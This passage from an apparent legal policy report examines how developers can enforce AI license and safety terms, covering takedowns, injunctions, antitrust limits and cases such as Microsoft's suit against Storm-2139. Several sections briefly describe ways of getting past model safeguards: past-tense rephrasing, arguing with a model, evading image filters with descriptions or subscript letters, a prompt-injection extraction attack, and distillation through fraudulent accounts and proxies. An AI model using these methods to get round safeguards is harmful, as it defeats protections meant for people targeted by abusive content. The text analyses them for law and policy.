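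If someone reposts a model, the developer can ask the hosting site to remove it. A formal notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives the site a reason to comply, because US law shields a host from liability for its users' infringement only if it removes the material promptly. The developer must identify the copyrighted work, say where the copy is, and state in good faith that the use is unauthorized, but doesn't have to prove infringement. These notices cover only copyright claims, and a developer that knowingly makes a false one can owe damages. If the uploader objects, the host normally restores the material within 14 business days unless the developer sues.

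In March 2023, after the weights of its first Llama model leaked, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub removed a program that downloaded the weights. People kept sharing the weights through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host. A takedown can make a model harder for casual users to find, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

### Ending the license

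To terminate a license, the developer must show that the license allows termination for this kind of breach, and must follow any notice procedure. If the developer has a patent on how the model runs, a user who keeps running it after termination infringes the patent. Further copying would infringe any copyright the developer has in the model.

Without either right, termination can backfire. The user doesn't need permission to run unprotected weights, and ending the contract may also end the promises in it. A careful drafter therefore adds a duty that begins at termination, as Meta's Llama licenses do by requiring the user to delete the model and stop using it. In the worked case, the developer could ask a court to enforce that promise against the first user, though it would struggle to check whether every copy was gone. The second user could keep using the model because they never accepted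 the license.

### Injunctions

A court can order someone to stop, but it may take months to reach a final decision. In the meantime, a federal court will issue a preliminary injunction only if the developer shows that it will probably win and meets a test much like the one for patent injunctions. Here too, the developer must show irreparable harm to itself, and danger to other people isn't enough. It might point to damage to its reputation if it can show that customers blame it for what the unfiltered model does.

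An injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with the defendant. A court could order the first user to take down the repost, but the order wouldn't bind strangers who had already downloaded it.

Injunctions are more useful when one identifiable company holds the only copies. Fastcase, a legal-research company, licensed its database to the legal AI company Alexi in 2021. According to Proskauer's *Data license restrictions in the AI spotlight* (2025), Fastcase alleges that Alexi later used the data to train and run a competing product. Fastcase sued in November 2025 and, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, wants a permanent injunction, damages, Alexi's profits and the destruction of the model weights trained on its data.

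Alexi denies any breach. The court refused Alexi emergency relief because the harm it described was "too speculative", as Proskauer reports. The dispute concerns a commercial restriction in a negotiated data license, so it isn't a test of safety terms, but it shows a remedy that a safety licensor might want. Destroying a model's weights could end the forbidden use completely if the company has kept them private, but if it has published them, destroying its own copy achieves almost nothing.

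### Damages

A developer that gave its model away will struggle to prove the loss that contract damages depend on, but its terms may offer another way to recover money. Newman and Sawicki found that virtually all the terms they examined include an indemnity, in which the user promises to cover the provider's costs if, for example, the user infringes someone's copyright. If a victim sued the developer over a user's conduct, a broad enough indemnity would let the developer recover its costs from the user. But the developer would first have to face such a claim, and the user would need enough money to pay.

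A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving loss, but usually only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. To register model weights, a developer would have to convince the Copyright Office that a human created them, which is the weakest part of its copyright claim.

The developer's own terms may also keep it out of court. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51 percent of the terms, many with an exception for intellectual property disputes. The exception might not cover a developer whose only claim is for breach of contract. Arbitration is usually private, so even a large award would do little to warn other users. A public judgment might deter businesses that can't hide, but like an award, it wouldn't remove any copies of the weights.

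### Why bypassing a guardrail usually isn't hacking

Developers can also look for claims outside the license. Two federal laws seem promising because they concern getting around technical barriers, and guardrails, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, look like technical barriers.

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film, and trafficking in tools for doing so. For measures that prevent copying, it bans trafficking in such tools but not the bypassing itself.

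Henderson and Lemley think that neither part fits guardrails. A guardrail limits a model's output, but someone who downloads an open-weight model already has access to the whole model. Guardrails also fail too easily to look like effective controls. Users have bypassed them by rephrasing a request in the past tense, by arguing with the model, and even by accident while customizing it with the developer's own tools.

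A developer could argue that its guardrails protect copyrighted books that the model has memorized, but this would concede the memorization that authors allege in their lawsuits against AI companies. The Copyright Office has also concluded that bypassing guardrails isn't circumvention under section 1201.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Some courts used to apply it to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had broken his department's rules by searching a license-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database.

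Under that reasoning, a customer who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has misused a service they were allowed to use. Some scholars have suggested that a refusal could count as a closed door, so that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the guardrails) gives the user access to a forbidden part of the model. Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch, since the user has only asked questions that the model answered. The argument is weaker still for downloaded weights, because the developer has handed over the whole model, including the parts that produce unsafe answers.

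State law gives developers only limited help against breaches of safety conditions. A company can sue for trespass to chattels (interference with its physical property), but in California it must show damage to the computers themselves or to its legal interest in them. One federal judge let X pursue this claim against Bright Data after X alleged that automated data collection had caused server failures. A flood of automated requests to a hosted model could perhaps support a similar claim. A single jailbreak wouldn't, nor would removing a filter on one's own computer, which doesn't involve the developer's servers.

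### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Both federal laws become much more useful when someone breaks into an account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen API keys (codes that identify paying customers) to enter the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. It built software that let other people generate images through the stolen accounts, and sold access to it. Users made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

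Microsoft emphasized in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that its terms of use prohibited all this, but it didn't sue for breach of those terms. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) instead lists claims for hacking under the CFAA, circumvention and trafficking under section 1201, trademark misuse, racketeering, trespass to chattels and interference with contracts. The trademark claim arose because the images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source.

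Most of Microsoft's case depends on the stolen keys. The company sued three users for entering the service without permission, although they apparently made nothing that violated its content rules. Other users evaded the filters by describing a celebrity's appearance instead of giving a name, or by replacing letters with subscripts. If they had done this through their own accounts, they would still have broken Microsoft's terms, but on Henderson and Lemley's reading they wouldn't have violated either federal law.

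In a more ambitious part of its section 1201 claim, Microsoft argued that its filtering software is a copyrighted work, and that evading the filters gave the defendants access to parts of its software they would not otherwise have reached. If a court accepted this argument, section 1201 could become useful against people who jailbreak hosted models. The argument would help much less with open weights, because the user already has a copy of any filter that came with the model.

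Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million, as an alternative to its actual losses. It asked for the same again for trafficking in the tools. No final judgment has been publicly reported, but in January 2025 a judge authorized Microsoft to seize a website that the group used, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft says that members of the group then began informing on one another, which helped it name four defendants, in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also referred other people to the police. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the seizure cut off the group's income.

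Microsoft says it ended the group's use of the stolen keys in September 2024 by replacing them, a cheaper remedy than the lawsuit it filed about three months later. The lawsuit helped it go after the people and the tools. A developer couldn't do the same to someone running downloaded weights, because there would be no key to replace and perhaps no website to seize.

### Disputes over published weights

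Disputes over open-weight models have led to much weaker remedies. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama to build a chatbot for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited military uses, and Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it didn't announce a lawsuit. A US court order would have been very hard to enforce against a Chinese military institute, and anyone who already had the weights could keep using them.

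Although the safety term in this case was clear and there was public evidence of a breach, the term gave Meta little more than a basis for expressing disapproval. Within days, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies use Llama, so the policy now distinguished between users by country as well as by purpose.

A commercial dispute in March 2026 ended more smoothly. Cursor, a popular coding tool, launched a model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Users noticed, and some Moonshot employees at first suggested that Cursor had broken Kimi's license, which requires large commercial products to display the model's name prominently. Cursor acknowledged the model's origin. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said it had used Kimi under an authorized arrangement through a hosting company.

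Publicity settled the matter in days without a court, largely because Cursor had a reputation to protect and could fix the problem by giving credit. A safety licensor could use the same pressure on a company that had quietly removed a filter, but it wouldn't work on a military laboratory or an anonymous user.

### Complaints about distillation

AI companies have complained most strongly about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on theirs. They have much more money at stake with it than with most safety breaches. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* cites reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, while DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI says was partly distilled from ChatGPT, needed about $6 million of computing. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the smaller one covers only the additional computing for training, but the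 gap still shows why developers worry.

OpenAI made its complaint against DeepSeek in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of violating its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic later accused Alibaba, in a letter to federal officials, of similar conduct between late April and early June, according to Gizmodo's *Everyone wants to build AI using someone else's work*. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

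The same month, a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), endorsed much of this. It names six Chinese companies and describes how they hid behind resellers and proxy networks. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another, which suggests that account suspensions at most slowed the campaigns. The agencies also recommended countermeasures for AI companies.

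There is no public report of a major AI lab suing over any of this. *License to Distill*, from the investment firm Variant, sorts the claims Anthropic could bring into copyright, contract, and a mix of torts and statutes. The copyright and contract claims would face the usual problems of unprotected outputs and preemption. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, though fraudulent accounts would help Anthropic argue that a rival obtained the information improperly. Even if Anthropic won, it might not be able to collect damages in China.

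These are mainly commercial disputes. The complaints have a safety side, because distillation can also spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the term the companies invoke protects them from competition, and they would have the same complaint against a rival that copied their safeguards perfectly.

### Lawsuits since Henderson and Lemley's study

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction under its terms of use. That finding now needs a qualification, because on February 26, 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, among other things. RIIPL, an information-policy institute at Rutgers University, reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of a prompt injection attack aimed at extracting confidential data.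 In such an attack, someone writes a prompt to make an AI system ignore its instructions.

OpenEvidence was protecting its business from a competitor. Microsoft's case involved harmful content, but Microsoft based its claims on stolen keys and didn't claim breach of its terms. As of December 2026, there is no well-known case of a developer seeking damages or an injunction for breach of a responsible-use term. Henderson and Lemley's finding therefore still holds for the terms that matter most for safety.

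They also predicted that developers would enforce bans on competition long before they enforced responsible-use terms, because market incentives favor enforcing the bans. The record so far fits this prediction, though there have been only a few cases.

### Why developers hesitate to sue

A developer that sues risks much more than losing the case. If a court decides that copyright law preempts its terms, every other user learns that they may be able to ignore them. Untested terms can still frighten people. Henderson and Lemley have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they note that a corporate user may give in to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one it would probably win.

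Winning in court could also hurt an AI company. AI companies train their models on material from websites whose terms often forbid it. If Anthropic persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly against a user, Reddit could cite the decision in its own case against Anthropic. Henderson and Lemley suspect that similar reasoning explains why Google hasn't sued the companies that collect YouTube videos in breach of YouTube's terms. Google also collects data from other people's sites, so it might lose more than it gained from a strict ruling.

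This conflict is less serious for safety terms than for bans on competition, because a developer could argue that a ban on making weapons has nothing to do with collecting data. But the developer has less reason to sue over a safety term, since most of the benefit would go to the public and the lawsuit would publicize that someone had used its model to cause harm.

### Harm that a license can't undo

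Licensing remedies mostly take permission away, which doesn't repair harm that has already happened. If someone uses a model to make and post sexual images of a classmate, closing the account or terminating the license leaves the images online. Any damages for breach of contract would normally go to the developer, not the classmate.

The classmate needs rights of her own. Under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. She can make that request without knowing which model produced the image or the terms of its license.

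Termination is still useful despite this objection. A company that runs an unfiltered model may harm people every day, so stopping it prevents further harm. Termination is most useful when the breach is continuing and the company still depends on the licensor, and least useful against a single catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon, which the licensor would probably discover too late.

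A licensor could also use the license to require a company to remedy its breach. A company that breached a safeguard duty might have to restore the filter within two days, warn its customers and compensate people who were harmed. This would help only if the company were known and solvent, but victims would get something from the license, and a court could enforce a more useful promise than one to delete a file.

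### The effect on safety research

Independent researchers test models by trying to make them misbehave, which the terms often forbid. The policy for Llama 3.2, for example, prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures and has no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have also threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaching the terms by distilling models.

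License terms are easier to enforce against researchers than against criminals because researchers publish their names and methods. Researchers also need continued access to hosted models, so a suspended account can end a project. In late 2023 Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from films. Someone planning a fraud can open another account. Strict enforcement could therefore reduce testing more than it reduces misuse, though nobody has good data on how much research the terms have prevented.

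Researchers have asked for a safe harbor, a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. Some wanted the Copyright Office to exempt AI safety research from section 1201, and the US Justice Department supported the exemption. The Office decided that no exemption was necessary because bypassing guardrails didn't violate section 1201. The decision removed one legal worry but left the companies' terms in place.

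In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also asked companies to protect researchers from account suspension, for example by letting an independent body such as a university approve researchers in advance. Researchers need both protections, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model.

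The obvious difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher. If the company decides, it can exclude its critics. If anyone can claim the title, so can the person who wants an unfiltered model for a crime. Judging the conduct and not the person avoids some of this problem. A developer could add a sentence to the filter duty in the worked case:

> You may remove the filter to test the model's safety, provided that you do not share the modified model or use it for any other purpose, and that you report serious flaws to us before publishing them.

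The first user would still be in breach because they reposted the model, but a researcher who removed the filter on a private computer and published the results after telling the developer would not be. The exception would weaken enforcement very little, since the developer had almost no chance of detecting private removal. It would make the results harder to check, because other scientists couldn't download the modified model and would have to remove the filter themselves, which the exception would also allow.

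## Staying within antitrust and misuse law

A licensor with a valid right, a clear term and a detected breach can still lose in court if the license unlawfully restricts competition. This risk depends mostly on whether one owner set the terms alone or competitors agreed on them.

### One owner or several competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and it can apply to a company acting alone.

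Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices.
2. The defendant shows that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

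A few kinds of agreement between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court won't consider any justification for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreement among AI developers to stop building and releasing models looks like a limit on output.

A license is an agreement too, so section 1 applies even when a single owner writes it. But the two sides are usually supplier and customer, and courts then apply the rule of reason. Under the licensing guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2017, the agencies consider whether a license harms competition that would have existed without it. Someone who had no right to run a model before getting a license would have a weak argument that the license reduced competition by requiring a filter.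 The agencies also generally don't challenge a license if its terms aren't plainly anticompetitive and the parties together have at most 20 percent of each market it significantly affects. A leading AI developer may well exceed that share, but the agencies would then examine its license more closely rather than automatically treat it as unlawful.

If ten developers agree that each will require the filter, the same requirement becomes part of an agreement among rivals about what they will sell. That agreement might survive the rule of reason, but the developers would have to defend it. Ten developers who separately choose the same published license, such as a RAIL, haven't agreed with one another, and parallel behavior alone doesn't violate section 1. If they exchanged messages promising to adopt the license together, they would have an agreement.

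### Which terms draw suspicion

Field-of-use limits, such as the home-radio restriction in *General Talking Pictures*, are usually lawful. The owner could have refused to license the invention at all, and an owner who can hold back some uses may be willing to permit many others. A weapons ban is a field-of-use limit, and it is especially easy to defend if the developer doesn't sell weapons software and so gains no customers from the ban.

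Tying means making a customer take a second product to get the first. It can be illegal if the seller has market power over the first product. A license that required users to buy the developer's own safety filter would raise this problem, particularly if other companies sold filters that worked as well. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois Tool Works v. Independent Ink* (2006) that a patent doesn't by itself prove market power, so a small licensor faces little risk. A large licensor can avoid the problem by specifying what the filter must block and letting the licensee choose the product, much as Black Forest Labs does.

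A safety licensor with a doubtful patent might want licensees to promise not to challenge it, since a successful challenge would free them all from the safety terms. Courts are unlikely to enforce that promise in an ordinary license. In *Lear v. Adkins* (1969), the Supreme Court let a licensee contest the patent it had licensed, because the public benefits when invalid patents are exposed and licensees often have the most reason to challenge them.

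A grant-back gives the licensor rights in the licensee's improvements. If those rights are exclusive, the licensee has less reason to make improvements, so the US guidelines treat non-exclusive grant-backs more favorably. A safety license might reasonably require licensees to share any better filter they develop, and a non-exclusive right is enough for that.

Bans on building competing models are the riskiest common term in AI licenses. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but Henderson and Lemley explain that courts are much warier when it agrees to deal only if the other side won't compete. In 2020, for example, a federal court in California rejected antitrust claims by hiQ, an analytics company that LinkedIn had tried to block from collecting public profiles. But in 2024 the same court refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to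 companies that had promised not to compete with it.

A developer could argue that its ban is meant to protect safety, because distilled models can lack the original's safeguards. That risk is real, but the ban also stops a competitor that would have added its own safeguards. Under the third step of the rule of reason, a court could ask why the license didn't instead require the new model to meet the same safety standard. The developer would need a good reason other than avoiding competition.

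### When misuse makes a right unenforceable

Patent misuse and copyright misuse are defenses to infringement. A court that finds misuse refuses to enforce the patent or copyright until the owner drops the offending term and the effects of the misuse have worn off.

The leading patent case is *Morton Salt v. Suppiger* (1942). The G.S. Suppiger Company leased patented machines that dropped salt tablets into cans, but only to canners who bought its unpatented tablets. When it sued Morton Salt for infringing the machine patent, the Supreme Court refused to enforce the patent while Suppiger was using it to restrain trade in salt. The Court didn't need to decide whether Suppiger had also broken antitrust law.

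Patent misuse has narrowed since 1988, when a statute began requiring proof of market power before tying counts as misuse. In *Princo v. ITC* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that an alleged agreement between Philips and Sony to suppress a rival technology for recordable discs wasn't misuse of the patents in the case, even if it might violate antitrust law. A court would therefore refuse to enforce a patent because of its owner's safety condition only if the condition distorted competition in a fairly specific way.

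Copyright misuse is a bigger danger for AI companies because its foundational case involved a ban on competing. Lasercomb sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard boxes, and its standard license barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. A customer copied the program, but the Fourth Circuit held in *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990) that Lasercomb couldn't enforce its copyright because it had used that copyright to suppress competition. The court ruled this way even though the customer hadn't signed the version of the license that contained the ban.

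The Fifth Circuit adopted the doctrine in *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999). A telephone switch maker licensed its software only for use with its own equipment, and a competitor copied the software to make compatible cards. According to Henderson and Lemley, the court objected that the license gave the switch maker indirect control over products its copyright didn't cover. Similar reasoning could apply to a developer that let people run its model only with the developer's own filter.

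These cases make it dangerous to put a safety term and a ban on competing in the same license. Meta's licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 combined a list of forbidden uses with a ban on using the models to improve other large language models. Suppose the license in the worked case did the same, and copyright protected the weights. The first user could defend against an infringement claim by pointing to the ban on competing, even if they had never wanted to build a competing model. The developer could then lose its best remedy for the unsafe repost because of an unrelated commercial term.

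If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer has no infringement claim for a misuse defense to defeat and can rely only on its contract. Henderson and Lemley think courts might still refuse to enforce particular contract terms on grounds of antitrust law or public policy. A safety licensor should omit the ban on competing, whether it expects to sue for infringement or breach of contract.

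### The new European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm. To spare companies from proving this case by case, the European Commission exempts whole categories of agreements. On May 1, 2026, Regulation 2026/877 replaced the previous exemption for technology licenses, according to the European Commission's *Technology licensing agreements* (2026). Companies with older agreements have until April 30, 2027 to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU updates Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation for fast-changing digital economy* (2026).

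The new regulation keeps the basic structure of the old one. The exemption applies only below certain market shares, long set at 20 percent combined for competitors and 30 percent each for other companies. An agreement loses the exemption entirely if it contains a "hardcore" restriction. Hardcore restrictions include controlling the other side's prices, limiting output, and restricting a party's research or its use of its own technology, according to a summary by Ukraine's intellectual property office, NIPO (2026). Milder restrictions, which have traditionally included exclusive grant-backs and bans on challenging a patent, lose the exemption themselves, but the rest of the agreement can keep it.

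A duty to keep a filter on the licensed model isn't on either list. A term that stopped a competitor from training its own models would probably be a hardcore restriction, because it would limit the competitor's research. European law therefore treats these terms much as US law does, though more mechanically.

Open-weight licenses may not qualify for the exemption. The old regulation covered rights such as patents and software copyright, but it covered know-how only if it was secret. Published weights aren't secret, and they may not count as software. If the new regulation defines covered rights the same way, the developer would have to assess its license individually under Article 101. A modest safety duty in a free license is still unlikely to restrict competition enough to violate that article.

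### Safety as a justification

So far, the safety terms themselves have caused few legal problems. The legal risk is much greater when competitors impose them together, as three Supreme Court cases show.

In the 1930s, American dressmakers complained that other manufacturers copied their designs and sold the copies for less. Neither patents nor copyright protected the designs, so the dressmakers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild and refused to supply shops that sold copies. The Guild inspected shops, heard cases in its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, many because they would otherwise have lost their supply.

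In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the Guild's boycott was illegal. It described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" that made and enforced its own rules for an industry. The Court reasoned that competitors couldn't combine to punish the copying of dresses even if copying had been unlawful in every state.

AI developers are in a similar position, because they probably have no copyright in their weights and want people who strip out the safeguards to be punished. If the major developers agreed to withhold their models from any hosting company that carried unfiltered versions, they would be doing almost exactly what the Guild did. The shared enforcer that Schmit and Wagner proposed could face the same objection if its members jointly cut off violators.

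Courts have since become more lenient. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a boycott is usually illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something its targets need to compete. This doesn't help safety licensing much, since a group with neither could do little to make anyone obey.

The developers could reply that they would be protecting the public, whereas the Guild was protecting its members' profits. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument to defend its code of ethics, which forbade engineers to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society said price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule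 of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and leave Congress to decide whether competition is good for an industry.

Felstead expects courts to resist the argument that competition in AI is too dangerous. A court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, though, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought or sold the product. The case also suggests how to defend a common safety rule. Developers could argue that a shared test makes competition work better, because buyers can't judge a model's safety and the test lets them compare products and trust new suppliers. That argument would support testing models and publishing the results much more easily than it would support an agreement to release fewer models.

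The third case is about who decides what counts as safe. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit, including the largest, Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid their expenses. The proposal failed by four votes.

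Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued. Allied Tube argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it was trying to influence the governments that adopted the code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument, even though Allied Tube hadn't broken the association's rules. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition, but only if they rest on expert judgment and the process for setting them keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the outcome.

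A large AI developer could do something similar by pressing for a test that only its own kind of safeguard passes. For example, a standard that required monitoring of every conversation would exclude open-weight models, even if other safeguards made some of them just as safe. Even if the developer sincerely believed in the requirement, that alone wouldn't make the process fair.

### The 2026 lawsuit and the request for a waiver

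These old cases became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. He then called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.

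He wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying users across the country.

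The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no leaked documents. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It alleges that Amodei's essay was the offer and his competitors' replies were the acceptance. The subscribers also cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

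This is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Executives can agree that an industry should slow down without promising one another anything, and companies may ask the government for new rules together. The subscribers don't object to such requests. According to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which is more useful to the subscribers. But they would still have to show that those talks produced a commitment to slow down, and not just an exchange of safety research.

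The subscribers also accept that each company may slow down on its own. A developer that writes its own safety license is similarly safe legally, but it would take a risk by announcing that it would add a safety term as soon as its competitors promised to do the same.

The waiver met opposition in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The idea had some support in Congress earlier in the year, when senators worked on a narrow exemption, according to Gold (2026)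 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns and published their answers in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them also rejected a formal exemption but wanted the agencies to give guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to weighing safety against competition, because officials could then excuse a restraint for any social goal they liked. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts or count their answers, so these are informed opinions more than a survey of the field.

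Guidance is scarce. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC listed joint licensing and conditional dealing with competitors as possible topics, and both matter for safety licenses. In July the agencies were still working on the replacement.

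Several of the Chamber's experts recommended that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure a company's lawyers, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented *Buist*. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

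### Three ways to organize safety terms

**A single licensor** faces the least antitrust risk. Critics can still object that a dominant developer would write safety terms that burden its rivals. It might demand expensive audits from competitors while exempting its own products, or use incident reports to learn a competitor's plans. The developer can reply that nobody has to take the license and that licensees have more freedom than they would without one. This reply is strong for a small licensor but weaker for one whose technology everybody needs. A licensor in that position should follow its own rules and have licensees send incident reports to an outside body.

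**A patent pool** could impose a common safety term on everyone who uses its members' patents. The usual defense of a pool is that it saves companies from negotiating separately with each owner of patents they need together. The Justice Department accepted this defense for the MPEG-2 video patent pool in 1997. Marks & Clerk trace patent pools back to nineteenth-century sewing machines.

A safety term is harder to justify this way, because the pool would work without it. Opponents could describe the term as an agreement among competitors about what the industry may build, which uses the patents to punish anyone who disobeys. If the term limited how capable a model could be or when a company could release it, they could call it a limit on output and ask the court to condemn it per se.

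The members' best reply is that the term is narrow, applies equally to everyone and leaves each owner free to license its own patents separately on other terms. But a company that disliked the safety term could then go to the individual owners, and some might sell it a license without the term. If the members promised not to license separately, the pool would enforce safety better but be much harder to defend. SAIL doesn't face this tradeoff for now because it doesn't appear to have a safety term.

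In a related design in Felstead's article, an auditor signs a separate contract with each developer instead of the developers signing a joint agreement. The auditor tests the models and triggers a pause when one fails. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop its competitors from working on similar models. An independent licensor could use the same design with separate licenses. In either case, a court could treat the separate contracts as parts of one deal if each developer signed only because the others did. The licensor would be safer if a failed test affected only the model that failed.

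**An independent standard** with a certification mark separates the safety rules from the developers' intellectual property. A certification mark, such as the UL mark on electrical appliances, is a trademark showing that other people's products meet a standard. Under US law, the mark's owner can't sell the products it certifies or refuse to certify one that meets the standard. These rules prevent some of the favoritism that the other designs allow.

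They don't prevent the largest developers from capturing the committee that writes the standard, as the steel companies did. Companies might also jointly exclude everyone without the mark. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its heater a seal of approval, and that utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer sue.

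The standards body can meet these objections by including users and outside scientists, publishing its tests, limiting any one industry's votes and hearing appeals. A 2004 federal statute guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, and limits the damages they can owe if they notify the antitrust agencies, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Each customer would also need to decide for itself whether to insist on the mark. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts thought a standards organization might be able to address AI safety without any change to antitrust law.

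This is probably the easiest way for competitors to share a safety rule, but it gives up most of a license's power to compel compliance. In the worked case, the second user could sell the unfiltered model without the mark. If they used the mark anyway, its owner could sue for trademark infringement, even without a contract or a copyright in the weights. The court could order them to remove the mark, but not to restore the filter.

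## When governments require, reward or reject license terms

A legislature can require someone to restore a missing safeguard, which the owner of a certification mark can't do. Governments can also make private safety terms more or less effective. California has regulated what happens when someone modifies a licensed AI system, the European Union gives developers legal relief that depends on their license terms, and the US Department of Defense has refused to accept a developer's limits.

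### California's rule for licensed AI systems

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 to help people tell whether an image, video or sound recording came from AI. The act doesn't cover text. It requires providers to embed a hidden marker that identifies the provider, the system and the time, and to offer a free tool that reads the marker.

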